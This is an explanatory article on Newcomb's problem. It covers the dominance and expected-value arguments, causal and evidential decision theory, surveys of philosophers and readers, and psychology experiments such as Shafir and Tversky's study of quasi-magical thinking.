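# How people and philosophers answer Newcomb's problem: surveys and experiments

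## The problem and the reasons people give for each answer

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice that someone else has already predicted. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised it in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend and published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In July 1973 Martin Gardner described it in his Mathematical Games column in Scientific American. So many readers wrote in that he gave Nozick most of the March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to answer them. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Since 1974, magazines, philosophers and psychologists have counted which choice people make, and their results differ widely.

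In Newcomb's problem, a chooser faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, which the chooser can see in most versions. The other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice. If the forecast was one-boxing, the predictor put the million in the closed box; otherwise the predictor left it empty. Nobody can change the contents now. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast.

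Nozick imagined the predictor as a being who, as far as you know, has never been wrong about your choices and has often correctly predicted what other people, many of them similar to you, would choose in this situation. He added that the closed box is empty if the being expects you to decide by flipping a coin, so you can't get around the prediction by choosing at random.

| | The predictor forecast one-boxing, so the closed box holds $1,000,000 | The predictor forecast two-boxing, so the closed box is empty |
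|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The two arguments

The dominance argument goes through the table one column at a time. If the million is there, both boxes together bring $1,001,000 and the closed box alone brings $1,000,000. If the closed box is empty, both boxes bring $1,000 and the closed box alone brings nothing. There is no third possibility, and your choice cannot turn one situation into the other. Two-boxing therefore pays exactly $1,000 more in either case, so you should take both. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), an article on Nozick's death, gives an everyday version in which the backs of the boxes are glass and your wife is sitting on the far side. She can see what is in them, and whatever she sees, she wants you to take both.

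The expected-value argument for taking only the closed box starts from the predictor's record. If you take only that box, the predictor has very probably foreseen it and put the million there. If you take both, the predictor has very probably foreseen that too, leaving you with $1,000. People who one-box almost always end up rich, and you have no reason to think yourself an exception, so you should take only the closed box.

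How good does the predictor have to be for this to work? Let p be the probability that the forecast is correct, and assume it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The expected payoffs, given each choice, are:

One-boxing: 1,000,000p + 0 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000p

Two-boxing: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, so p > 0.5005.

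That accuracy is barely better than a coin toss. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that with a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. If each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. It rises to 0.55 when the large prize is only ten times the small one.

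Real people may not switch at an accuracy close to 0.5005. Nozick guessed in 1969 that with a predictor who was right only 60 percent of the time "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". Neal disagrees and guesses that many people would still take only one.

A predictor's overall success rate is not strictly enough information to run the expected-value argument, although most people will assume that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Slate points out that if most people one-box, an ordinary predictor could be right more than 70 percent of the time by forecasting one-boxing for everybody. That predictor would also fill the closed box for everybody, so the two-boxers would all leave with $1,001,000. If the accuracy is p₁ for one-boxers and p₂ for two-boxers, the same algebra shows that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only when p₁ + p₂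 is greater than 1.001. For a predictor who always gives the same forecast, the sum is exactly 1.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers usually associate the two arguments with two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one does it, and it recommends one-boxing whenever p is above the threshold. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it brings about, and on the standard reading it recommends two-boxing. In the notation of Sjölander (2026), *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the evidential theorist maximizes E(U | A = a), the expected payoff among cases where the agent does a, while the causal theorist maximizes E(U(a)), the expected payoff if an outside intervention set the act to a.

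In Newcomb's problem, this difference affects which probability is used to calculate the expected value of each act. A causal theorist has some degree of confidence, q, that the million is in the box, and uses the same q for both acts because neither can affect whether it is there. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever the value of q. This calculation does not use p, the predictor's accuracy.

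In Gardner's 1974 column, Nozick defends this way of reasoning with a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing scholarship would be evidence that the man who died was his father and that he has the gene himself. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father is. He adds that a clear case does not by itself settle an unclear one, and that anyone who offers the parallel should explain why Newcomb's problem feels so much less clear.

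One-boxers reply that their side nearly always gets the million, and ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is rational. In a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer gives the two-boxers' response, which is that we should compare people who had the same opportunities. Among people facing a full box, or among people facing an empty one, those who took both always get $1,000 more than those who took one.

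People can one-box without being evidential decision theorists. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, by Greene and colleagues, lists half a dozen other philosophical routes to one-boxing. Functional decision theory, for example, bases its argument on a dependence between the choice and the prediction that is "algorithmic" rather than evidential. Wolfgang Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should one-box too.

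Greene and colleagues also report Dilip Ninan's point that a causal theorist who gives even slight credence to the idea that the choice affects the contents should take one box. Suppose there is a probability c that the choice determines what is in the closed box. With the usual prizes, one-boxing then gains c × $1,000,000 in expectation and costs $1,000, so it pays if c is above one in a thousand. This matters a good deal for interpreting any poll, because few people reading a story about an uncanny predictor could be sure their credence was below that.

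The two camps may be answering different questions. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, model the problem as two incompatible games. In one, the predictor controls how closely the forecast tracks the choice, and the chooser should take one box. In the other, the chooser acts independently of the forecast and should take both. They argue that the wording of the problem does not specify which game the chooser is playing. Neal objects that making the choice independent of the forecast removes the predictor's skill, which is essential to the problem. The forecast can be correlated with the choice without the choice causing it. The two-games reading is therefore open to dispute as an account of the philosophical puzzle, but it is quite plausible as a guess about how ordinary respondents interpret a short description, and the letters to Scientific American support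 it.

### The letters to Scientific American

The first sizeable count of answers comes from those letters. Gardner gave Nozick more than 650 pages of them, and Nozick tallied the first 148 from readers who tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four said the predictor cannot exist because assuming he exists leads to a contradiction.

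Nozick puts the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers at about 2.5 to one, though 2.4 is more accurate. One-boxers made up 71 percent of those who picked a side but 60 percent of all 148 respondents, because 22 people declined the choice as offered. A poll that allowed only the two standard answers would have missed these people. One of them tried to cheat by proposing to sell the contents of whatever he was about to choose to a bystander for $10,000. Some others objected that a choice someone can predict with near certainty is not free, so the problem calls for a free choice that its own setup rules out.

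The reasons are more informative than the totals, though Nozick doesn't count how many readers gave each one. Many one-boxers calculated that one-boxing has the higher expected value if the probability that the predictor is right exceeds .5005, and saw no problem. Others reached the same answer by treating the order of events as unimportant. One reader from Virginia thought the situation was equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. Many thought the dominance argument was an attempt to outwit the predictor, who would have foreseen it. Nozick says this is too simple, because a convinced two-boxer fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks two-boxing is right.

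Several correspondents went further and suggested that if such a predictor were real, we might have to give up the idea that causes cannot run backward in time. Anyone who believes in backward causation can one-box to get the million into the box, and a causal decision theorist with that belief would do the same. Newcomb offered a variant meant to challenge this view, in which the predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper and the closed box pays out only if the number is prime. The challenge is that your choice seems unable to make a number prime. Nozick replies on the believers' behalf that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote down.

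Such a belief can affect people's answers even if they don't hold it firmly. In the Slate article, the writer would take both boxes against a human predictor working from statistics about women, left-handers or Republicans, but would probably take one against a genie or a god, even though the payoffs are the same, out of concern that the choice might somehow affect the earlier prediction. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky later proposed that people can act this way without holding the belief, and called this quasi-magical thinking.

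Some readers' answers also depended on when the predictor made the forecast. They would take both boxes if it came before they began thinking about the problem, but would try to settle on one if it came after, since their thoughts might then influence it. This causal reasoning can lead to either answer, depending on a detail that a short description can easily leave vague.

The two-boxers' reasons were no more uniform. William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, came close to the causal theorist's diagnosis. He wrote that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when the question is what a given individual would get from each choice. Most of the other two-boxers made almost no attempt to explain where the one-boxers went wrong.

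Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, would also take both boxes "without hesitation", but not for the extra thousand dollars. He expected the closed box to be empty. He saw taking both as a vote for free will and "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty", and he was willing to give up a million dollars for that. A tally would count his answer with Bamberger's, but Asimov's is evidence of how much he valued defiance, which the payoff table leaves out.

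The tally is more lopsided than the split Nozick had described earlier, but both reports can be accurate because they cover different groups, and neither group is a representative sample of a wider population. In 1969 Nozick wrote, in the passage that Slate quotes, that he had put the problem to many friends and students and that they "seem to divide almost evenly", with large numbers on each side thinking the other half silly. If opinion among the letter writers were also even, chance would produce a split as lopsided as 89 to 37 far less than once in ten thousand tries. But many of the people Nozick asked were presumably philosophers or philosophy students, and professional philosophers in later surveys lean toward two-boxing. The letters came from readers of a popular science magazine who had just seen both arguments laid out and cared enough to write.

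Greene and colleagues report a larger number for the same episode. They say that readers were invited to send in their opinions after the 1974 discussion, and that 483 of the 652 who responded, about 74 percent, would one-box. The only piece by Gardner in their references is the March 1974 column, which contains neither number and did not ask for votes. Gardner urged readers who wished to write again to read Nozick's original paper first. The closest figure to 652 in the column is "more than 650 pages of letters", which is a count of pages, not people, and would not explain the 483.

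Gardner returned to the subject in a 1986 book that reprinted the column. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), a French account of the episode, he used his addendum to argue that no such predictor could exist. The addendum contains no second tally. The 652 responses may come from somewhere else, but so far only the count of 148 letters has a known origin. The share of one-boxers is similar in both, at 74 percent in the count of 652 and 71 percent of those who chose in the count of 148.

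## Surveys of philosophers and polls of readers

Gardner heard only from readers who chose to write to him. The two PhilPapers surveys give better evidence about professional philosophers because they started from a list of names. The philosophers Bourget and Chalmers ran the first in November 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and reported it in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014). It was for faculty at 99 leading departments in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, chosen mainly from a ranking called the Philosophical Gourmet Report, and 931 of them took part. In October and November 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers, including regular faculty at most philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, regardless of ranking, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of those invited, 1,785, or 23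 percent, finished the survey.

### The question and the answers

The full question in both years was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It didn't specify the prizes or the predictor's track record, so respondents had to rely on whatever version they remembered.

The Newcomb item also doesn't specify whether philosophers should report what is rational or what they would actually do. These can differ, since someone who is fairly sure that two-boxing is rational might still take one box and give up the thousand dollars, in case they are wrong about the theory and two-boxing costs them a million. Some of the other items in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* are more specific. The item on the trolley problem, about diverting a runaway trolley from five people toward one, ends with "what ought one do?" The one on the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies whatever experiences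 you like, has "would you enter?"

Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" either answer, and the headline percentages combine these two levels of support. The discussion document for the second survey, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), lists ten further options from 2009. Respondents could accept both answers, reject both, accept an intermediate view or accept another alternative. They could also say that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, that they were not familiar enough with the issue or that they were undecided. Finally, they could choose "other" or skip the question. The summary results group all ten under "other".

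In 2009, according to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 of the 931 target faculty (31.4 percent) favored two boxes, 198 (21.3 percent) favored one, and 441 (47.4 percent) fell under "other". In 2020, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0 percent of the 1,071 people who answered favored two boxes and 31.2 percent favored one. Those figures leave out the 714 people who skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. They made up 40 percent of everyone who finished the survey, a larger share than for any of the other 39 questions that went to all respondents. Many professional philosophers evidently have no view on Newcomb's problem because they don't know it well.

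### Whether the margin narrowed

In the headline figures, the two-boxers' lead shrank from 10.1 percentage points to 7.8. This doesn't necessarily mean that one-boxing is gaining ground among philosophers, because the two sets of figures use different denominators and cover different departments. The table separates these two differences. Its last column gives the two-boxers as a share of those who chose a side, which doesn't depend on how many people were unfamiliar with the problem.

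| Group | One box | Two boxes | Lead for two boxes (points) | Two-boxing share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 99 leading departments, all respondents | 21.3% | 31.4% | 10.1 | 59.6% |
| 2020, wider group, without the unfamiliar | 31.2% | 39.0% | 7.8 | 55.6% |
| 2020, wider group, all respondents | 18.7% | 23.4% | 4.7 | 55.6% |
| 2020, comparable departments, without the unfamiliar | 28% | 43% | 15 | 61% |
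| 2020, comparable departments, all respondents | 20.1% | 31.2% | 11.1 | 60.8% |

If the only correction is to put the 714 back into the 2020 denominator, to match how the organisers counted in 2009, the lead falls to 4.7 points and the narrowing looks bigger. But the narrowing disappears when similar departments are compared. The organisers identified 100 departments in 2020 that met much the same criteria as the original 99. Among the 648 respondents there, the lead was 11.1 points, slightly larger than in 2009, and the two-boxing share had risen from 59.6 to 60.8 percent.

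PhilPapers uses the term "swing" for the change in an answer's relative strength between its surveys. Relative strength is the answer's percentage minus the average percentage for all the answers to that question. With two answers, this is half the lead. Two-boxing had a relative strength of 5.05 points in 2009 and 5.55 in 2020, a swing of half a point toward two boxes.

The organisers also compared the answers of philosophers who had been in the 2009 target group and responded again in 2020. This group favored two boxes over one by 35.0 to 23.1 percent in 2009 and by 33.5 to 21.7 percent in 2020, for a swing of zero. Some individuals may still have changed sides, since switches in opposite directions cancel out.

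The comparable departments therefore show no narrowing. The lower two-box share in the 2020 headline figures comes from the departments that were new to the survey. Subtracting the comparable departments from the 2020 totals leaves about 410 philosophers who chose a side, about 51 percent of them for two boxes. (This assumes that nearly everyone in the comparable departments was also in the wider group.) Even the drop in the headline share from 59.6 to 55.6 percent is small for samples of this size. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. For the same reason, a real shift of a few points in either direction among the leading departments could have gone unnoticed.

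The response rate was 23 percent, so the people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among respondents as in the target group, and women were underrepresented. When the organisers reweighted the answers for gender and specialization, the share of two-boxers among respondents who chose one box or two fell from 55.6 to 55.0 percent. They could not correct for traits missing from their database, such as a liking for puzzles.

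### Decision theorists, students and theists

Decision theorists, who specialize in this kind of problem, favor two-boxing more strongly than other philosophers, and in 2020 the gap between the two groups was one of the largest on any question. The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives the 2009 figures for the 31 decision theorists who took part: 19 for two boxes, eight for one and four for neither. Of the 48 who answered in 2020, 73 percent favored two boxes and 21 percent one. Among those who chose a side, the share favoring two boxes rose from 70 to 78 percent, but the groups are so small that three specialists changing their minds in 2009 would have moved that year's share by 11 points. It is safer to conclude that a clear majority favored two boxes both times than that the majority grew.

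Philosophy undergraduates could also take the 2009 survey, and 217 did. More than half, 114, said they weren't familiar enough with the problem. The 75 who chose a side split almost evenly, with 40 favoring one box and 35 favoring two. Across both groups, 40 of the 75 only leaned toward their answer. The share favoring two boxes was 13 points below the faculty's 60 percent, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 30. The students had volunteered, so they may not be typical of philosophy students in general.

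In the 2009 data, atheism was weakly correlated with two-boxing (0.125 across 655 pairs of answers). Most theists with an opinion were one-boxers, while atheists favored two boxes. But whether a philosopher believes in God accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in answers to Newcomb's problem. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that theists were readier to submit to a superior being's power. Another thought two-boxing appealed to people who pride themselves on being rational, because one-boxing feels to them like magical thinking. A correlation this small can't show which explanation is right, and both could be wrong.

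In 2020, one-boxers also outnumbered two-boxers among communitarians in political philosophy (84 to 67), virtue ethicists (112 to 100) and philosophers who regard wisdom as a central aim of philosophy (96 to 88). With dozens of groups to compare, a few would lean toward one box by chance. Most of the arguments for two-boxing also circulate in the analytic mainstream, and these views may be more common among people at some distance from it. A more speculative explanation for the virtue ethicists' answers is that virtue ethics is about what kind of person to be, and the predictor rewards a kind of person.

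### Polls of readers

Polls outside philosophy departments have many more respondents but worse samples. Alex Bellos, who writes a puzzle column for the Guardian, put the problem to its readers in 2016 and received 31,854 votes. In his version, the predictor had never been wrong, and readers saw a case for each side from Arif Ahmed and David Edmonds before voting. One-boxing received 53.5 percent of the vote and two-boxing 46.5 percent.

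The same percentages appear in Yost and Mebius's *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video that the science channel Veritasium had released by March 2026. The channel also polled its audience and got more than 24,000 responses, two-thirds of them for taking one box.

If these polls were random samples of the same population, each would be accurate to within about a percentage point, but they differ by 13 points. At least one of them must therefore be wrong by more than six points as an estimate of what people in general would do. More votes would have reduced the error due to chance, but not the bias from counting only people who follow a puzzle column or a science channel and chose to answer.

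The description of the predictor doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Bellos's predictor has never erred, which ought to encourage one-boxing, while the supercomputer in the Veritasium video has been right "almost every time". Yet Bellos's poll had fewer one-boxers. Veritasium's viewers may have read a different description, since they must have voted before the video was finished for the result to appear in it. Bellos's readers had just seen a two-boxer's argument, which may have won some of them over. Any of these differences could have affected the result, and comparing the totals can't show which one did because the polls differ in all of them at once.

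Votes also don't show why people chose as they did. One of the video's presenters, who calls himself a fervent two-boxer, says he would take one box if his choice could change the past, if he were playing repeatedly and could build a reputation, or if he could commit himself before the computer made its prediction. A voter who imagined any of these situations would count as a one-boxer while agreeing with him about the standard problem.

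Some commenters on the LessWrong post gave even less theoretical reasons. One said he would take one box because he would never risk a million dollars for an extra thousand because of arguments about a problem that bored him. When asked what he would do if the large prize were only $1,500, he first switched to two boxes, then decided he had got it backwards and would still take one. Another commenter suspected a trick and would take both boxes to avoid losing anything.

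LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, has also polled its members, whose answers were far more lopsided than those of any group above. In its 2012 survey, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two, so 90 percent of those who chose were one-boxers. Another 379 were unsure, didn't understand the problem or gave no answer. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued forcefully for one-boxing on the site, and according to the post, almost everything there on decision theory either defended that answer or assumed it. The survey is therefore good evidence of what this community thinks, but almost no evidence of how people answer when they first meet the problem.

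The post also tested whether LessWrong's one-boxers were only hedging in case two-boxing is the wrong theory. In a further poll of the site's readers, most were at least 99 percent confident in one-boxing, and 77 percent were at least 80 percent confident. People that confident aren't mainly hedging. The author reasonably calls the test weak, since the respondents were again volunteers from the same site.

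Decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls on the problem they could find. Professional philosophers, especially decision theorists, tended to favor two-boxing by a substantial but not overwhelming majority. Other groups mostly leaned toward one-boxing, as did the Scientific American letters. The largest polls came closest to an even split, and the most lopsided included two LessWrong surveys and some polls whose respondents resembled LessWrong's readers.

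The later Veritasium poll was almost as large as the Guardian's, but its result was far from even, so the size of the largest polls is not a good reason to treat their near-even result as the most accurate. Together, the polls make it hard to attribute the lean toward one-boxing outside philosophy to a single unusual audience. But nearly all of these audiences were people who enjoy puzzles or arguments, so they could share a bias. Psychologists have since put the problem to non-philosophers they recruited themselves.

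### Why specialists favor two boxes

About 47 percent of undergraduates are two-boxers, compared with about 60 percent of faculty at leading departments and 70 percent or more of decision theorists. An obvious explanation is that the dominance argument is harder to appreciate than the expected-value argument, and those who study the problem longest come to see why it is right. If so, a two-boxer could cite the surveys as expert opinion in their favor.

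Specialists are unlikely to misread the problem. Ordinary respondents may take both boxes because they hope to outwit the predictor, but decision theorists know that the setup rules this out. James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, describes the problem much as a one-boxer would. He also accepts that a causal decision theorist would want to become a one-boxer before the prediction, if that were possible.

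The surveys compare different people at different stages, so answers can differ between stages because some people leave the field and others stay. Someone who finds the dominance argument compelling may be more likely to go into a field where causal decision theory is a leading view. Compared with other faculty, the 2009 decision theorists were also more often atheists, physicalists about the mind, and compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if everything has a prior cause. Studying Newcomb's problem is unlikely to have made them atheists, so some of the difference between them and their colleagues probably existed before they entered the field.

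Philosophy of religion shows how strong this kind of selection could be. In 2020, 78 percent of its specialists who took a side were theists, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. Many of these specialists presumably chose the subject because they already believed in God, rather than being converted by studying the arguments. The organisers say that their data cannot show, in any field, whether specialising changes philosophers' views or their views lead them to specialise.

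The conventions of a field could also produce agreement without better understanding or selection. LessWrong is a useful comparison because its members had also read a lot about the problem, and nine out of ten favored one-boxing. Reading about Newcomb's problem evidently doesn't lead everyone to two-boxing, so it must matter which arguments people read and what the people around them think. The post's author, who favors one-boxing, suggests that more of the site's readers might take two boxes if academic decision theorists argued for it there, or if there were less social pressure to one-box. He also guesses that graduate students would shift toward one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on programs that can inspect each other's code, but he doubts that the shift would come close to matching LessWrong's majority.

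As with professional philosophers, it is unclear whether LessWrong changes its members' minds or attracts people who already favor one-boxing. One commenter said he was persuaded by what he read on the site. Another had met the problem elsewhere and found one-boxing obvious before he read Yudkowsky on it. A third proposed testing the two explanations by putting the problem to people who resemble LessWrong's readers but have never read about it there.

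If more years in the profession pushed philosophers toward two-boxing, those who answered in both 2009 and 2020 should have moved that way as a group, but they didn't. Few of them were decision theorists, so we can't conclude much about specialists from this. For philosophers in general, though, any learning must happen mostly before they get a permanent post. During those years they also choose a field, pick up its habits, and either stay in philosophy or leave, so only a study that followed the same students through that period could separate the explanations.

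## Shafir and Tversky's experiment and quasi-magical thinking

In 1979 the decision researchers Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson put Newcomb's problem to 19 people, and 17 of them (89 percent) one-boxed. Greene and colleagues call this the first controlled study of the problem. With so few participants, the true share among people like them could be anywhere from about 67 to 99 percent.

It is also unclear what the 17 thought they were doing. Greene and colleagues suspect that some participants imagined backward causation. If they did, their answers would show what they believed about the predictor, not how they think people should choose.

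### The computer program and its record

Shafir and Tversky tried to rule out that interpretation by making the predictor less mysterious. In their experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the predictor was a computer program. Forty participants saw the problem on a screen at the end of a session of games played for points. They read that a program had analyzed their preferences during the session and had already predicted their choice in this last problem. Greene and colleagues add that the program supposedly worked from an established database. The program did not exist, but participants could easily imagine how it might work without any influence running backward in time.

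Box A held 20 points. Box B held 250 points if the program had predicted one-boxing and nothing if it had predicted two-boxing. According to the instructions, 92 percent of earlier participants who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. Participants told the experimenter their choice before pressing a key to see the contents, so that the program could not change its prediction at the last moment.

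If participants took this record at face value, the expected payoffs given each choice were:

One-boxing: 0.92 × 250 = 230 points

Two-boxing: 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 points

The program was right about 92 percent of one-boxers and 83 percent of two-boxers. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the two accuracies total more than 108 percent, and here they total 175 percent. The dominance argument still applies, since two-boxing earns 20 more points whatever is in Box B.

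Twenty-six participants (65 percent) one-boxed and 14 (35 percent) two-boxed. This is weak evidence that most people would one-box, because if people were evenly divided, a group of 40 would split at least this unevenly about one time in 12. The share of one-boxers was lower than MacCrimmon and Larsson's 89 percent, as one would expect if the computer program made backward causation harder to believe in. But the prizes and the setting had also changed, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 16.

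Unlike the polls, this experiment had real rewards, though small ones. Participants earned six dollars on average, and Neal suspects they knew only that little was at stake in the final problem. Leaving 20 points behind may have felt like no sacrifice. However, the sure prize was 8 percent of the large prize, much more than the usual 0.1 percent. Neal also notes that Shafir and Tversky do not say how they filled Box B. That doesn't matter for the result, because participants chose before they saw what was in it.

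### The prisoner's dilemma and the disjunction effect

Newcomb's problem was a small part of Shafir and Tversky's research. Their main experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator 25. A player therefore got 10 more points by defecting if the other cooperated, and 5 more if the other defected, so there is a dominance argument for defecting.

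The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005) illustrates the connection with two identical players who each choose between one box and two. A million dollars is waiting for you if your double one-boxes, but not otherwise. You can't affect your double's choice, but it will probably be the same as yours.

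Shafir and Tversky had 80 students play a series of these games through a computer, with a new opponent each time so that nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. In most games the students did not know what the other player had chosen, but in some the computer told them beforehand.

| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
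| Nothing about the other player's choice | 37% |

The last figure is surprisingly high. The other player must have either cooperated or defected, so if uncertainty itself made no difference, the cooperation rate among players who didn't know the other's choice should have been between 3 and 16 percent. It was more than twice the higher figure. Some students cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, even though they would have defected if they had learned it, whichever choice it was.

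Shafir and Tversky call this pattern a disjunction effect. It occurs when people prefer one option if they know that an event has happened, and also if they know that it hasn't, but prefer the other option if they don't know. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose the same option either way, you should also choose it when you don't know which is true.

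They had found the same effect in simple gambling. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), they asked students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them a second round. *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017) reports that, among 98 students, 69 percent would play again after a win and 59 percent after a loss, but only 36 percent if they did not know the result. Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people have one reason to play after winning and a different one after losing. While the result is unknown, they have neither reason clearly in mind and are reluctant to think through both cases. People followed the principle when the researchers made them aware of what they would prefer in each case.

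One-boxing seems to fit the same description. If participants could see 250 points in Box B, practically everyone would take the other 20 as well, and if they could see that it was empty, they would certainly take the 20. Yet when they couldn't see inside, 65 percent took only Box B. Shafir and Tversky concluded that one-boxers, like the cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, had not worked through the consequences of their choice in each possible situation.

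### Acting as if the choice mattered

A failure to think through the two cases explains why the dominance argument had so little influence on people, but not why they were drawn to cooperating or to taking one box. To explain that, Shafir and Tversky proposed quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome that is already settled, without believing that they can. Unlike someone who mistakenly believes that taking one box puts points in it, a quasi-magical thinker who takes one box would, if asked, deny having any influence.

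The distinction came from an experiment that Tversky had published with George Quattrone in 1984. Participants held an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it, and then exercised. The experimenters told them that there are two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer life, and that tolerance for cold water after exercise reveals which type a person has. They told half the participants that a healthy heart increased this tolerance, and the other half that it reduced it. The participants then put their arms back in the water.

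Most participants changed how long they kept their arms in the water in whichever direction supposedly indicated a healthy heart, though this couldn't change the type of heart they had. Most denied that they had tried to change their times, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy. Quattrone and Tversky saw this as self-deception, since the good news convinced only people who did not admit to themselves that they had arranged it.

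The cold-water experiment therefore supports the idea that people can try to produce a good sign without believing that the sign produces the good outcome. Quattrone and Tversky also asked people what they had been trying to do. Without that question, they would have had trouble distinguishing self-deception from a sincere belief that the water could help. It is less clear that one-boxers were also trying to produce a good sign without believing it could affect the outcome. Deliberately enduring the cold for longer spoils the test, because the result no longer reflects the heart, but the program was supposed to predict deliberate choices, so one-boxing on purpose doesn't spoil its forecast.

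*Avoiding greedy behavior in situations of uncertainty* (Arad, 2014) provides more recent evidence that people avoid a better option for magical reasons. Forty-nine participants in London each chose one of six prizes, from £16 to £23, wrote the amount on a sticker and put the sticker on one face of a die. They won that amount if the die landed with the sticker on top and got £5 otherwise. The chance of winning was the same for every prize, so participants had no reason to choose less than £23, but 31 percent did.

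Arad suggests that many of the students who chose a smaller prize felt that greed would bring bad luck. Of 35 other students who tried to explain these choices, 46 percent suggested some kind of magical thinking. In a second experiment, many participants still avoided the largest prize even when the experimenter couldn't see what they had chosen, so they were not just trying to look modest. Those who avoided the largest prize also tended to believe that one should not tempt fate.

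Taking both boxes can look greedy too, and some one-boxers may have felt uneasy about taking everything. Arad's participants faced no predictor, so the expected-value argument for one-boxing could not have influenced them. Her experiment therefore shows that magical feelings can make people give up money for nothing, at least when the cost is small. A participant in London who chose £21 had an expected loss of a sixth of £2, or about 33 pence. We can't tell from this experiment how many of Shafir and Tversky's 26 one-boxers had such feelings, because the expected-value argument also gave them a more respectable reason to leave a box behind.

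### Good reasons for one-boxing

Greene and colleagues report that Shafir and Tversky saw no grounds for taking one box once backward causation was ruled out, and so attributed the choices of the 65 percent who took one box to quasi-magical thinking. Evidential decision theorists would disagree, because they think the program's record of predictions is itself a good reason to take one box.

They would also say that the comparison with the disjunction effect is misleading. The sure-thing principle relies on averaging. If two-boxing is 20 points better whether Box B is full or empty, it is 20 points better on average, provided that the probability that the box is full is the same for both choices. An evidential decision theorist puts that probability at 92 percent for one-boxing and 17 percent for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher average, 230 points to 62.5, even though it is 20 points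 worse in each separate case.

Once the box is open, the choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. A consistent evidential decision theorist would therefore two-box after seeing either the points or an empty box, and one-box when the contents were hidden. Shafir and Tversky treat this same pattern as a sign of poor reasoning.

The same defense is available in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose you think the other player will choose as you do with probability s. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is 75s + 25(1 − s) for cooperating and 30s + 85(1 − s) for defecting, so cooperating is better when s is above about 0.57. Students playing other students at the same university might well have thought that most people would reason as they did. Once the computer revealed the other player's choice, they no longer had this reason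 to cooperate, and most of the cooperation disappeared.

Tversky and Shafir's explanation is most convincing for the students who refused the second gamble. Evidential reasoning can't justify their refusal, since wanting to play again is not evidence about how the first round turned out. But those students refused because they had no clear reason to play, whereas the information on the screen gave the one-boxers a clear reason for their choice. The gambling result shows that people sometimes fail to think through the possibilities, but it doesn't show whether the one-boxers made that mistake.

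Dilip Ninan points out that even a slight credence that the choice has a real influence can justify one-boxing on causal grounds, without evidential decision theory or magic. But Shafir and Tversky's prizes make this explanation less plausible. If c is the probability that the choice determines what is in Box B, one-boxing gains 250c points in expectation and gives up 20, so c has to be above 8 percent. That is 80 times the threshold with the usual prizes, and it is a high probability to assign when the predictor is an ordinary computer program.

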